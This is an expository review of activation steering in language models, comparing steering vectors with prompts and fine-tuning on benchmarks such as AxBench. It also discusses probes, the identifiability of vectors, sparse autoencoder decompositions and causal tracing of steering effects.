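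Wu and colleagues found that the grade for answering the request fell steadily as steering strength rose, whichever method produced the vector. For each trait, they tried 14 strengths, chose the best one using five questions and reported its score on five others.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and vectors on AxBench

The AxBench benchmark tests 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. For each concept, a stronger model wrote 72 replies that include it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary replies for contrast. Another model also wrote one prompt for each concept.

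Fine-tuning took three forms. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA keeps them fixed and trains small tables of numbers to add to them. LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations, so it is closely related to steering. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, is even closer to steering because it trains a single vector, both to detect the concept and to make the example replies more likely.

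| Method | Steering, Gemma 2 2B | Steering, Gemma 2 9B | Reading the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Probe direction | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

The steering scores run from 0 to 2. The last column gives the chance that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

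On the smaller model, fine-tuning worked about as well as a prompt. The larger model gained a lot from prompts and almost nothing from LoRA or any of the vectors, probably because larger models are better at following instructions. These results don't show how well fine-tuning could work, because it used only 72 example replies per concept, and Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts. But the ordinary steering vector scored only about a third as high as the prompt on one model and less than a quarter as high on the other.

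### From a broad trait to a single word

AxBench may understate how well steering vectors work because many of its concepts are narrow. Wu and colleagues took them from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and those descriptions lean towards particular words. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same trait at three levels of detail. In one personality example, the broad target is to express autonomy, the middle target is to express it through self-directed choice, and the specific target is to use the word "self-authored". In a sentiment example, the three targets are enthusiasm, celebratory emphasis and the word "hooray". The study has 72 targets, and its grades for trait, request and fluency run from 0 to 4.

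The table gives the combined scores for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over personality, sentiment and features of language. The trained vector comes from training on pairs of replies, one that met the target and one that didn't.

| Target | No steering | Prompt | Difference of means | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1.19 | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Middle | 1.18 | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Specific | 0.07 | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |

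In their text, Xu and colleagues report that the score for difference of means fell from 2.76 to 0.07. These figures are slightly below the averages of the scores they list for each domain, but the drop is nearly the same either way. On specific targets, the vector did no better than no steering, even though the researchers had searched for the best strength. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern.

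An average over many replies probably captures little of a word that each reply uses only once. A constant vector also pushes every token by the same amount, whereas "hooray" belongs in one or two places. Xu and colleagues think this difference in detail between prompts and vectors helps explain why prompts clearly beat steering vectors on AxBench.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 grade the trait from 0 to 100. Vectors scored about as well as prompts on personality traits (averaging 91 against 88) but much lower on public figures such as Marie Curie (51 against 89). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a model's manner but can't supply the biographical knowledge that an impersonation needs.

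The personality result overstates steering's advantage because it counts only the trait. Across all behaviours, the steered replies averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, while the prompted ones averaged about 88 and 80. A score combining all three measures would probably have put the prompt ahead on personality too.

### Methods that narrow the gap

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began with what a prompt does to a model's activations. They ran a model on a flattering reply together with the prompt that had asked for flattery, then on the same reply without the request, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference, which is the prompt's contribution at each token, was large at some tokens and almost nothing at others. They therefore let the strength of their vectors depend on the activation:

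$$h'=h+\alpha\,\max(0,\;w\cdot h+b)\,v$$

Training picks w, b and v so that the steered activations match the prompted ones as closely as possible. Suppose w is (1, 0, 1) and b is −2. At a token with activation h = (1, 2, 0), w·h + b is −1, so the software adds nothing. At a token with h = (1, 2, 3), w·h + b is 2, so the software adds 2αv.

With a vector of this kind in every layer, Gemma 2 9B scored 1.12 on AxBench, against 1.08 for prompting. The 2B model scored 0.87 against 0.73, though its answers became noticeably less relevant. On the 9B model, the difference of means scored 0.32, a constant vector in one layer, trained to imitate the prompt, scored 0.90, and constant vectors in every layer scored 1.05. Most of the gain over the difference of means thus came from the training target and from steering more layers, and only a small part came from varying the strength by token. The example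 replies on AxBench came from a stronger model than the one being steered, which may also have helped.

Prompts still worked better than steering vectors for many formatting instructions. Gemma 2 9B followed these instructions 86 per cent of the time with a prompt and 72 per cent with the best vectors. Adding a vector to the prompt raised the rate to 93 per cent.

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely each method reproduced the prompt's effect inside Llama 3.2 3B. At the layer where they added it, an ordinary single-layer vector left the activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, though later layers partly reversed this. So a vector and a prompt can both make a model flatter the user through quite different changes to its activations.

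*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* presents a method for removing unwanted content from a steering vector, such as the length that a formality vector also encodes when the formal replies are longer. The method finds directions along which activations vary more for the target concept than for several other concepts, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies along those directions. Length varies for every concept, so this should remove most of it.

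To test this, the researchers took about 90 per cent of the examples for ten concepts from a single topic. The uncorrected vector was then closely aligned with the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.85), and its score fell by 46 per cent. The corrected vector, which was computed without specifying the topic, was nearly at right angles to it (0.07), and its score fell by 12 per cent.

In the paper's main AxBench comparison, which used a different judge, the correction raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 0.48 to 0.84, below the prompt's 1.03. On Big Five traits and basic emotions, the corrected vector beat the prompt in all three models tested. But the prompt was one short sentence telling the model to focus on the concept, while the researchers tuned the vector's settings separately for each concept. On a test of truthfulness, Gemma scored 72 with the prompt and 80 with no intervention, so a better-worded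 prompt might have closed some of the gap.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, suspect that earlier studies underrated steering vectors because they searched too narrow a range of strengths. Activations differ in length from layer to layer, so the best strength can be in the thousands, and a search between 0.4 and 1.5 would miss it. Blas and colleagues built Big Five vectors from 1,000 short first-person statements per trait and set one unit of strength to half the distance between the average activations of the two sets of statements. They then raised the strength one unit at a time until the replies stopped being fluent.

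In 11 of 14 models, these vectors beat an established method of personality prompting by 4 to 16 per cent on questions about what the model would do in a given situation. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found the reverse in 2025 with very similar vectors. Combining a vector with a prompt worked best in 13 of the 14 models. The result may not hold for longer text, since the replies were at most 64 tokens long and all began with "I would".

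You can also change the vector partway through a reply, which you can't do with a prompt. Blas and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write an essay on *Finding Nemo* and switched to a sadism vector in the middle. The essay then called Nemo's anxious father "a master of manipulation and control". The passage reads fairly smoothly, but it no longer describes the film.

### Good for reading, poor for steering

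On AxBench, a probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but steering with the probe's direction worked less than half as well as with the difference of means. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept did not improve steering either. Those features scored 0.16 for steering, compared with 0.17 for features chosen by their descriptions.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (December 2025) found a similar split for personality. Llama 3.3 70B answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explained each answer in character. The researchers used these explanations as persona prompts, recorded the model's activations, and fitted a direction for each trait that predicted the characters' scores. The directions also separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, most cleanly in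 the middle and later layers.

Steering with the directions worked only in a narrow setting. When the model had to choose the five statements out of ten that suited its persona, its choices shifted from introverted to extraverted as the steering strength increased. When the prompt described an extraverted character, the model made extraverted choices at every strength, including those meant to make it introverted. Its open-ended answers hardly changed at strengths up to 0.4 and became gibberish above that.

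The set-up may explain part of this weakness, because the software added the vector only at the last token of the prompt. Blas and colleagues found that steering more of a reply's tokens has a stronger effect. The character description, by contrast, stayed in the prompt, where every later token could attend to it. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning seems more reliable for now, though they did not test it.

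A direction can predict a trait perfectly but have no effect on the output if the rest of the model doesn't use it. Suppose the fourth entry of the last layer's activations is always 1 in formal replies and 0 in casual ones, and every row of the unembedding matrix has 0 in that position. A probe on that entry would always identify the style correctly, but adding 1 to the entry wouldn't change any logit.

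A probe may also detect a trait accurately by cancelling something unrelated to it. For example, if the second entry of an activation depends on the topic, and the first equals the second plus 1 when the reply is formal and equals the second otherwise, a probe can detect formality by subtracting the second entry from the first, which cancels the effect of the topic.

| Topic | Casual reply | Formal reply |
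|---|---|---|
| Weather | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Refund | (4, 4) | (5, 4) |

The first entry alone doesn't separate formal replies from casual ones, because a casual reply about a refund scores 4 and a formal one about the weather scores 1. The first entry minus the second is 1 for every formal reply and 0 for every casual one, so a good probe points along (1, −1). But going from casual to formal changes the activation by (1, 0), which is the difference of means. Steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second entry, which pushes the model towards a different topic.

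An accurate probe does not always give the best steering vector. Blas and colleagues trained probes on activations recorded while a model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a statement described it. These probes made no mistakes on new examples, but each of the four kinds of probe direction gave the strongest steering of open-ended replies in at most about 2 per cent of comparisons. The difference of means from the same "Yes" and "No" activations was strongest in 1 per cent, while the one computed from the statements themselves was strongest in 90 per cent. The problem therefore seems to lie more with the activations than with the probes, which had probably learned to tell "Yes" from "No".

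Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Japan is located in". A probe could recognise the target answer with more than 93 per cent accuracy at every layer of a model, but steering at the early layers did nothing. Instead of using a probe, Billa applied the model's last step, the vocabulary table, to an earlier layer's activations and counted how often the right token ranked first. Across 24 simple two-way distinctions, the highest count at any layer predicted how much a vector could raise the target's probability, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

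In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, applying a steering vector from London to Paris at layer 13 had no effect. With the vector applied at layer 22, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

This can't fully explain style, because personality vectors mostly work best in the middle layers. From there, the later layers can still turn the push into words that suit the sentence, whereas a one-token fact needs a push directly toward that token.

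### Predicting which traits will respond

Researchers disagree about whether a vector is more likely to work when its two sets of examples lie far apart. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) across their 50 behaviours, while *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reported a correlation of 0.76. With 50 behaviours, chance could hide a weak correlation but is unlikely to hide one as strong as 0.76, so the difference more likely comes from what each pair of researchers measured.

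| | Bas and Novak | Bhattarai and Alhanai |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Gap between the positive and negative examples | Squared gap between the two averages, divided by the spread within the sets |
| Success | Average trait grade of free text | How fast the model's preference between two fixed answers grows with strength |
| Coverage | 50 behaviours, one layer of one model | 38 sets of questions, many layers of six models |

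Bhattarai and Alhanai's ratio is close to the Fisher ratio that Hoppe and colleagues used to compare layers. It gives a lower score to a trait whose examples vary a lot within each set, which a plain gap does not do. Bas and Novak's measure is also unclear, because they describe it in one place as a gap in activations and in another as a gap in trait scores.

The two kinds of success differ even more. In free text, the trait grade rises with steering strength, peaks, and then falls as the reply becomes incoherent. When the test is a preference between two fixed answers, the model writes no reply that could become incoherent. Part of the 0.76 may also come from how Bhattarai and Alhanai scaled their vectors. They multiplied each vector by the strength without first making all the vectors the same length, so longer vectors changed the activations more at the same strength.

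Their ratio probably does reflect something real, though. In artificial data where they knew the true direction of the trait, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction. They report only correlations and did not test fluency. A high ratio is therefore a reasonable sign that a vector will shift the model's choice between two answers, but not yet that the model will write a readable paragraph with it.

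### What uneven success can support

A control's average score can hide when it works. A vector that scores 1 on every question has the same average as one that scores 2 on half the questions and 0 on the rest. The second may be more useful to someone who knows which questions it works on, but it supports a narrower claim about the model.

In Llama 3.3 70B, moving the activations along the extraversion direction changed which statements the model picked when the prompt described no character, but made no difference when the prompt described one. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that the model's extraversion depends on this direction. On Woodward's account, the direction can explain the model's choices only for prompts without a character.

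Failures also need careful interpretation. The vector's weak effect on open-ended answers might mean that the direction plays no part in them, or that adding the vector once, at the end of the prompt, was not enough. The earlier dispute over prompts and Big Five vectors depended partly on the range of strengths people had tested. Before taking a failed vector as evidence about a model, a reader needs to know which layers, tokens and strengths the researchers tried.

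Predictors such as Billa's can make a limited claim about steering more precise. For example, a researcher could go from claiming that a vector sometimes changes the answer to claiming that it does so at layers where the vocabulary table can already read the answer off the activations. Readers would then know where to expect success and failure, and could check the claim on a new model.

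## Whether a steering vector shows how the model represents a trait

A steering vector that fails is weak evidence about how a model represents a trait, because the researchers may have picked the wrong layer or strength. A vector that works seems more informative, but even one that makes replies formal on every topic may not be the direction the model itself uses to represent how formal to be. The usual descriptions of steering encourage the assumption that it is. For example, the survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as directly manipulating "the model's internal representations".

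### From a working vector to a representation

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Adding v to the activations makes the replies more formal.
2. Only the direction that the model itself uses for formality could do that.
3. So v is the model's representation of formality.

Experiments can settle step 1. Step 2 usually goes unstated, and it is false even for a tiny model. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the later layers use only the first. Adding one to the first entry raises the logit of "exquisite" by one and leaves every other logit unchanged. Adding the vector (1, 0) therefore multiplies the odds of "exquisite" over "yummy" by about 2.7, and adding (1, 5) does the same. The two vectors are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.20, yet they have the same effect on the output for every word, prompt and steering strength.

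A vector like (1, 5) can easily arise by accident. For instance, the second entry might track topic, and the formal examples might be mostly about business while the casual ones are mostly about holidays. Someone who assumed that this vector shows how the model represents formality would conclude that the model represents it mainly as a matter of topic.

Step 2 can also fail because the vector acts through something the model never uses. Suppose there is a third entry that is zero in every text, and the vocabulary row for "exquisite" has a 1 in that position. Steering along (0, 0, 1) makes the model more likely to write "exquisite", although that entry never affects the unsteered model's word choice. This is the reverse of the example in the last section, where a probe could read information from an entry that had no influence on the output.

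*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on explaining neural networks, raises this possibility for steering in general. It recommends testing with interchange interventions, which copy an activation from a run on one text into a run on another. The third entry is the same in every text, so copying it changes nothing, and the test would correctly show that it plays no part in the model's ordinary choices. The paper argues that an analysis without interchange interventions "will fail to uncover how the network reasons", though it may still uncover how to control it.

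### A proof that many vectors would do

In *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) generalized the point about (1, 0) and (1, 5). They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from longer or shorter copies of it, gives the same outputs on every prompt at every strength. They argue that without further assumptions no steering vector is identifiable, even for someone who can read and edit the activations at one layer.

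Their main argument approximates the effect of a small push by a straight line:

$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv$$

Here o is the list of logits, and J, the Jacobian, is a table with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each entry of the activation. Each number is the rate at which one logit changes as one activation entry changes. In the two-entry model, the row for "exquisite" is (1, 0) and every other row is (0, 0). The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, such as (0, 5). Since J(v + v₀) = Jv, adding any such vector to v leaves the approximate output unchanged. If the null space contains any nonzero vector, infinitely many vectors have the same approximate effect on the output as v.

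Venkatesh and Kurapath also argue from a symmetry. If you multiply every activation at a layer by an invertible matrix A, and the next layer's weights by the inverse of A, the model's outputs stay the same but its steering vector changes from v to Av. This is correct, but it compares two models with different weights. It shows that the numbers in a steering vector can be interpreted only together with the weights that act on them. It does not show that two vectors are equivalent within one model, which is the case that matters for explaining a particular model.

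They then tested the claim on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each trait they built v from 50 pairs of prompts, such as requests for a formal and a casual message about technology trends. They steered each model with v, and again with v plus a random vector at right angles to it. They scored the replies by counting formal or informal markers and measuring features such as sentence length, and expressed the gap between the two average scores in standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.10, a gap of 0.12 standard deviations is 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

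One version of the paper covers formality, politeness and humour, with average gaps of 0.08 and 0.10 in the two models. The current version covers five traits, with average gaps of 0.12 and 0.13. By convention, a gap under 0.2 is negligible. The current version also compares vectors built by two different methods. In one case, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the trait scores they produced differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

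### Weak points in the proof and the test

The proof requires J's null space to contain nonzero directions, which is not guaranteed. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and activations of about 4,000 entries, J has far more rows than columns, so every direction may well affect some logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect the null space to be large because a model's outputs vary in comparatively few ways, but their argument treats directions with very small effects as having none, and they did not measure J.

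The null space also has to be the same for every prompt, because J depends on the prompt. Suppose J's row for "exquisite" is (1, 0) in a restaurant review but (1, 0.2) in a letter. The steering vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) both raise the word's logit by 1 in the review, but in the letter the first raises it by 1 and the second by 2, so a researcher who tried both prompts could tell the vectors apart.

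Steering vectors are also often large, and a straight-line approximation holds only for small pushes. Models rescale each activation before the next step uses it. For example, suppose the toy activation has a third entry that steering does not change, and it starts at (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. Rescaled to length one, its first entry is 0.60. A push of 0.1 along the second entry changes that by only about 0.0001, so the second entry looks irrelevant. But adding (1, 0, 0) raises the rescaled first entry to 0.71, while adding (1, 5, 0) lowers it to 0.53, because the large second entry now takes up most of the length. Two vectors that are equivalent for small pushes can therefore have opposite effects at full strength.

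A more basic problem with the experiment is that the random addition must have been small. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe choosing it so that the combined vector stays about as long as v, and by Pythagoras's theorem, a large addition at right angles to v would make the combined vector much longer. In the main test, the addition had length one. If v has length 10, the combined vector has length 10.05 and a cosine similarity of 0.995 with v. It would be surprising if a vector so close to v behaved differently.

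It is also doubtful that v had much effect. In the three-trait version, the random vector alone scored between 96 and 102 per cent as high as v. This probably means that the scores barely depended on steering, and that v, v plus noise, and noise alone all produced roughly the text the model would have written anyway, rather than that any random vector makes a model formal, polite and funny. The traits may have had little room to rise. Differences of up to 0.022 in formality were less than 2.5 per cent of the score, which suggests that the score was already near 0.9 out of 1. The two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 may likewise have had similar effects only because neither did much.

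An appendix to the five-trait version has a harder test, which uses random vectors with the same norm as v. These vectors moved the logits between 0.54 and 1.05 times as far as v did. If random directions mostly lay in the null space, they would hardly have moved the logits.

So the experiment does not show that real steering vectors come in large equivalent families, and the proof shows it only for small pushes under an untested assumption. Still, a vector's success doesn't show which part of it produced the effect. Even the cosine of −0.54 is compatible with a single true direction. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, but in the two-entry model both have exactly the same effect as (1, 0).

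### What would pin a vector down

Venkatesh and Kurapath list assumptions that would make a vector identifiable. One is that the true vector has few nonzero entries, which would favour (1, 0) over (1, 5). Another is that the trait stays the same across several settings while the accidental features change. In the business and holiday example, a researcher would collect formal letters about holidays and casual chat about business until the second entry averages out. A researcher could also require the vectors at neighbouring layers to be consistent with each other, or assume that different traits vary independently.

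Collecting more varied examples is the safest of these, because it adds evidence. The others add assumptions about the model, which may be false. If a model spreads formality over many entries, a method that assumes few will return the wrong vector. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues assume few changes in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*. Their method learns from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways at once and looks for a small set of directions that accounts for the differences. They report that separate training runs with different settings arrive at similar directions, and that the method separates strongly correlated concepts. Agreement between runs is a necessary check, but runs that share a false assumption can agree on the wrong directions.

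All of these remedies assume that a single direction represents the trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests checking this by comparing the individual pairs' difference vectors before averaging them. In the earlier example, the formal and casual replies differed by (3, 0, 0) for the weather question and (1, 0, 2) for the refund question. The mean, (2, 0, 1), has cosine similarities of 0.89 and 0.80 with them, so it represents both fairly well. The paper argues that when the differences point in very different directions, a constant vector poorly approximates the change from an activation without the trait to one with it. Such a vector tends to steer unreliably, and the average then describes the set of examples more than the model.

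### Matching vectors against learned features

If a vector's own numbers can't show what it represents, perhaps a catalogue of the model's directions can. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to produce one. It rewrites each activation a as a sum of a few items from a list of thousands of learned directions, called features:

$$f=\max(0,\;W_{enc}\,a+b_{enc}),\qquad a\approx W_{dec}\,f+b_{dec}$$

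Each number in f is the amount of one feature, and training pushes most of these numbers to zero. An activation from a restaurant review might be 3 of one feature plus 2 of another. Researchers, or other language models, then read the texts in which a feature is strong and give it a label such as "restaurant reviews" or "formal register".

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026) used this catalogue to test whether a vector that steers a model towards a concept also encodes that concept. If it does, its decomposition should contain the matching feature more often than chance. Shukla tried 950 concepts, four ways of building vectors and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. In all 20 combinations of method and layer, the matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4 per cent of concepts, which was not significantly better than chance. Vectors calculated directly from activations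 aligned with some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Vectors produced by training steered best, yet were nearly at right angles to the features for their own concepts.

An earlier paper gives reason to distrust such decompositions. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) decomposed a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the same Gemma model. They also decomposed a vector of zeros, which should contain no features. Four of the five strongest features were the same in both, and the strongest scored 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros.

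The strongest feature switches on because of b_enc, a constant the autoencoder learns. Ordinary activations share a component that is present whatever the text. Along this feature's direction, that component is large and negative, so the autoencoder learns a b_enc of about +86 to offset it, which usually keeps the feature near zero. A steering vector is the difference between two activations, so the shared component cancels, and b_enc alone switches the feature on. Lengthening the steering vector doesn't help because it doesn't restore the shared component.

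Mayne and colleagues also note that the formula cannot produce negative amounts. A formality vector should strengthen formal features and weaken casual ones, but the autoencoder assigns zero to any weakened feature. For corrigibility, 51 per cent of the features that were active on either set of examples were stronger on the examples without the trait. Some weakened features also show up as false increases in other features. One had a cosine of −0.82 with a feature that was almost never active in the examples. Because the steering vector pushed against the first, the decomposition wrongly showed it pushing towards the second.

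These objections apply most strongly to feeding a steering vector through the autoencoder. They apply less to measuring the angle between the vector and a feature's own direction, so Shukla's result for the trained vectors is harder to dismiss. Even so, the result shows only that two methods disagree, and the error may be in the features. On AxBench, features that detected a concept well were weak steering vectors, and their automatic labels are often wrong. A vector might also strengthen a concept by changing 50 features slightly, with none of them in the top 20. Mayne and colleagues propose a fairer comparison, decomposing the activations with and without the trait separately and then subtracting one decomposition from the other. This gives the autoencoder only the kind of input it was trained on, and the differences can be negative.

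### Whether steering recreates the model's own state

We can also test the inference without a catalogue. If steering puts the model into the state it naturally reaches when it shows a trait, then copying that state into the model should also produce the trait, and the steering vector should be about as large as the natural change. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) checked both predictions on two simple tasks, turning verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English words into Spanish in a Llama model.

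Shih and colleagues used prompts with ten worked examples followed by a new word. They shuffled the examples' answers, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato" and the task was no longer clear, then tried to restore the right answer by editing the activation at the last token. The steering vector was a function vector, which is an average of what certain attention heads output when the examples are correct. They measured how much each edit raised the right answer over a rival one, as a share of the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and all later layers.

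| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied in at one layer | 1% | −2% |
| Steering vector, shrunk to the natural size | 1% | 2% |
| Steering vector at its working size | 54% | 82% |
| Other directions of the same length | 18% to 67% | −32% to 9% |

The working vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, so they worked by pushing the model far beyond anything it does itself at that point. The last row shows that the direction mattered in Llama, where no other direction of the same length came close. In Qwen, only a random direction was clearly worse, at 18 per cent. Three others worked slightly better than the steering vector: the natural change for each prompt, the average of such changes over other prompts, and the function vector for a different task. Testing only the intended vector in Qwen would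 therefore have wrongly suggested that the effect was specific to that vector.

The model may still have a state for the task even though the copied activation failed, because information about the examples may be spread over many tokens and layers. A copy at one token and one layer would then miss most of it. Shih and colleagues also chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so their results don't show how common the pattern is.

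Persona vectors may be less extreme. A difference of means at strength 1 is, by construction, as long as the average natural gap between replies with and without the trait, and Feng and colleagues' sliders ran only from −2 to 2. Activation capping on the Assistant Axis is less extreme still, because it moves an activation only up to a position that the model often reaches without steering. But a change of normal size can still be unnatural if it goes in a direction that the model's activations never take.

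### Following the effect through the model

The dispute so far is about the vector itself, but it is more constructive to study what happens after the vector enters the model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) does this for one behaviour in three small models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

The researchers treated the model as a network of connections, each running from the output of one component to the input of a later one. For each connection, they estimated how much of the steered reply would return if only that connection carried its steered value. This is a form of activation patching, the standard way to trace an effect. They then kept the most important connections, set all the others to their unsteered values and checked how much of the steering effect remained. Between 8 and 11 per cent of the connections were enough to recover 85 per cent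 of the effect.

Cheng and colleagues repeated this in two of the models with vectors built in three ways, one as a difference of means and two by training. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their pathways overlapped by about 90 per cent. The pathway found for one vector also recovered the effect of the others, whereas random sets of connections twice as large recovered less than a tenth of it. The vectors' most important entries also overlapped more than chance would predict.

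This is what the example of (1, 0), (1, 2) and (1, −2) would look like in a real model, with different vectors sharing the part that later layers respond to. If this is what happens, identifying that response could be more useful than arguing about which vector is the true one.

Cheng and colleagues then held attention fixed. For each token of the reply, they ran the model without steering and saved every attention weight, then ran it with steering using the saved weights. This reduced the steering effect by only about 9 per cent on average (3 to 15 per cent across models and tests). Fixing the value vectors instead reduced it by 64 per cent, and removing the vector's direct influence on the MLPs reduced it by 45 per cent. The steering effect therefore depended mainly on changes in the information the attention heads passed on, and very little on changes in where they attended.

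A steered model's attention map may look almost the same as the unsteered model's, even if their replies have nothing in common. When software adds the same vector to every token, all the keys in a head move by the same amount. This changes every score in a row equally, which doesn't affect the softmax, so only the change in the query can redirect attention. The value vectors also all change by the same amount, and because the attention weights sum to one, the head's output shifts by that amount whatever the weights are. For example, suppose the value vectors change by (1, 0) for the head at "was" in "The food was". The head's attention weights are 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, and its output shifts from (2.75, 0.49) to (3.75, 0.49). In real models, rescaling makes these cancellations approximate.

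The tracing also helps to interpret vectors that look meaningless. When Cheng and colleagues applied the vocabulary table to one trained vector, they got fragments such as "disambiguazione". After particular attention heads converted the vector, the same table gave words that fitted the behaviour. One head produced the opposite of the intended concept, which suggests that part of the vector's effect opposes the intended one.

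The study covers one behaviour, so it can't show whether a vector for an unrelated trait would act through the same connections. If the busiest tenth of a model's connections carries the effect of almost any vector added at a given layer, the overlap is weaker evidence about the behaviour than it seems. Cheng and colleagues also traced the steered model, and the unsteered model may produce the same behaviour through different connections.

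### Tracing a style

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied traits closer to style in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*. They started from pairs of whole replies that differ in one respect, such as verse and prose. They estimated how much each attention head contributes to the difference, then steered only the heads that contributed most. Because these estimates were made before any steering, they are evidence about the model's ordinary computation.

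The experiments tested writing in verse and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in models with 11 to 14 billion weights. A third test concerned refusals. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the trait, relevance and fluency. The table gives success rates with a difference-of-means vector, averaged over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads.

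| Task | Model | Traced heads | Heads chosen by a probe | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in verse | Qwen | 28% | 17% | 17% |
| | OLMo | 34% | 12% | 11% |
| | SOLAR | 46% | 15% | 13% |
| Less sycophancy | Qwen | 78% | 66% | 64% |
| | OLMo | 70% | 64% | 53% |
| | SOLAR | 79% | 71% | 60% |

For verse, steering the traced heads worked at least one and a half times as well as steering random ones, and more than three times as well in two models, so verse seems to depend on particular heads. For sycophancy, random heads worked nearly as well as the traced ones, and at some settings a random 3 per cent of the heads succeeded every time. A researcher who eliminated sycophancy by steering 3 per cent of the heads might therefore wrongly conclude that those heads were specific to it, when almost any others would have worked.

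The results for verse are also mixed. With a different method of building the vector, the heads chosen by a probe did better than the traced ones in Qwen (45 against 20 per cent) and in SOLAR. On new sets of prompts, success ranged from 20 to 80 per cent for verse and from 10 to 30 per cent for sycophancy. For some models and traits, steering every head worked as well as steering the selected ones, as Zeng, Lee and colleagues also found with V-Steer. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suspect that careful selection will matter more for finer goals, such as controlling several traits at once.

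Tracing can also mislead, because activation patching tests components one at a time and can miss how they act together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes these as hidden interaction effects. Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to keep a reply in verse. Removing one changes nothing because the other still keeps the reply in verse, so each looks irrelevant, though removing both would turn the poem into prose. If instead both heads are needed, restoring only one does nothing, and each again looks irrelevant. A traced pathway is therefore better evidence of how the model represents a trait than a working vector is, but it isn't a full account of the mechanism.

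### Control as evidence, and what it leaves open

Some researchers regard successful control as the best evidence for an explanation of a model. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) propose judging explanations this way in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. If a method identifies a feature as representing references to Paris, then strengthening that feature should make the model mention Paris more. An explanation that fails this test is wrong or useless, and one that doesn't identify anything to change in the model can't be tested this way. They have a good point, because intervening on the model showed that the probes that read a trait perfectly steered it badly.

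Their test also requires more than a steering vector usually provides. The label must predict the effect in advance, whereas a formality vector is made from formal text, so it is less surprising when it produces formal text. Most current methods did not do well on the test, and results across four models and 210 open-ended prompts were inconsistent across features and models. The best method for simple topics was applying the vocabulary table to earlier layers. Strong interventions often produced less coherent text than a simple prompt did.

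The critics accept all this but differ on what more is needed. Venkatesh and Kurapath want a unique vector, which seems too strict. Being able to set a thermostat by a dial or an app is no reason to doubt that it has a target temperature. *Causal Abstraction* requires evidence about states that the model reaches by itself, which is fairer because a claim about how a model represents formality is a claim about its behaviour when nobody is steering it.

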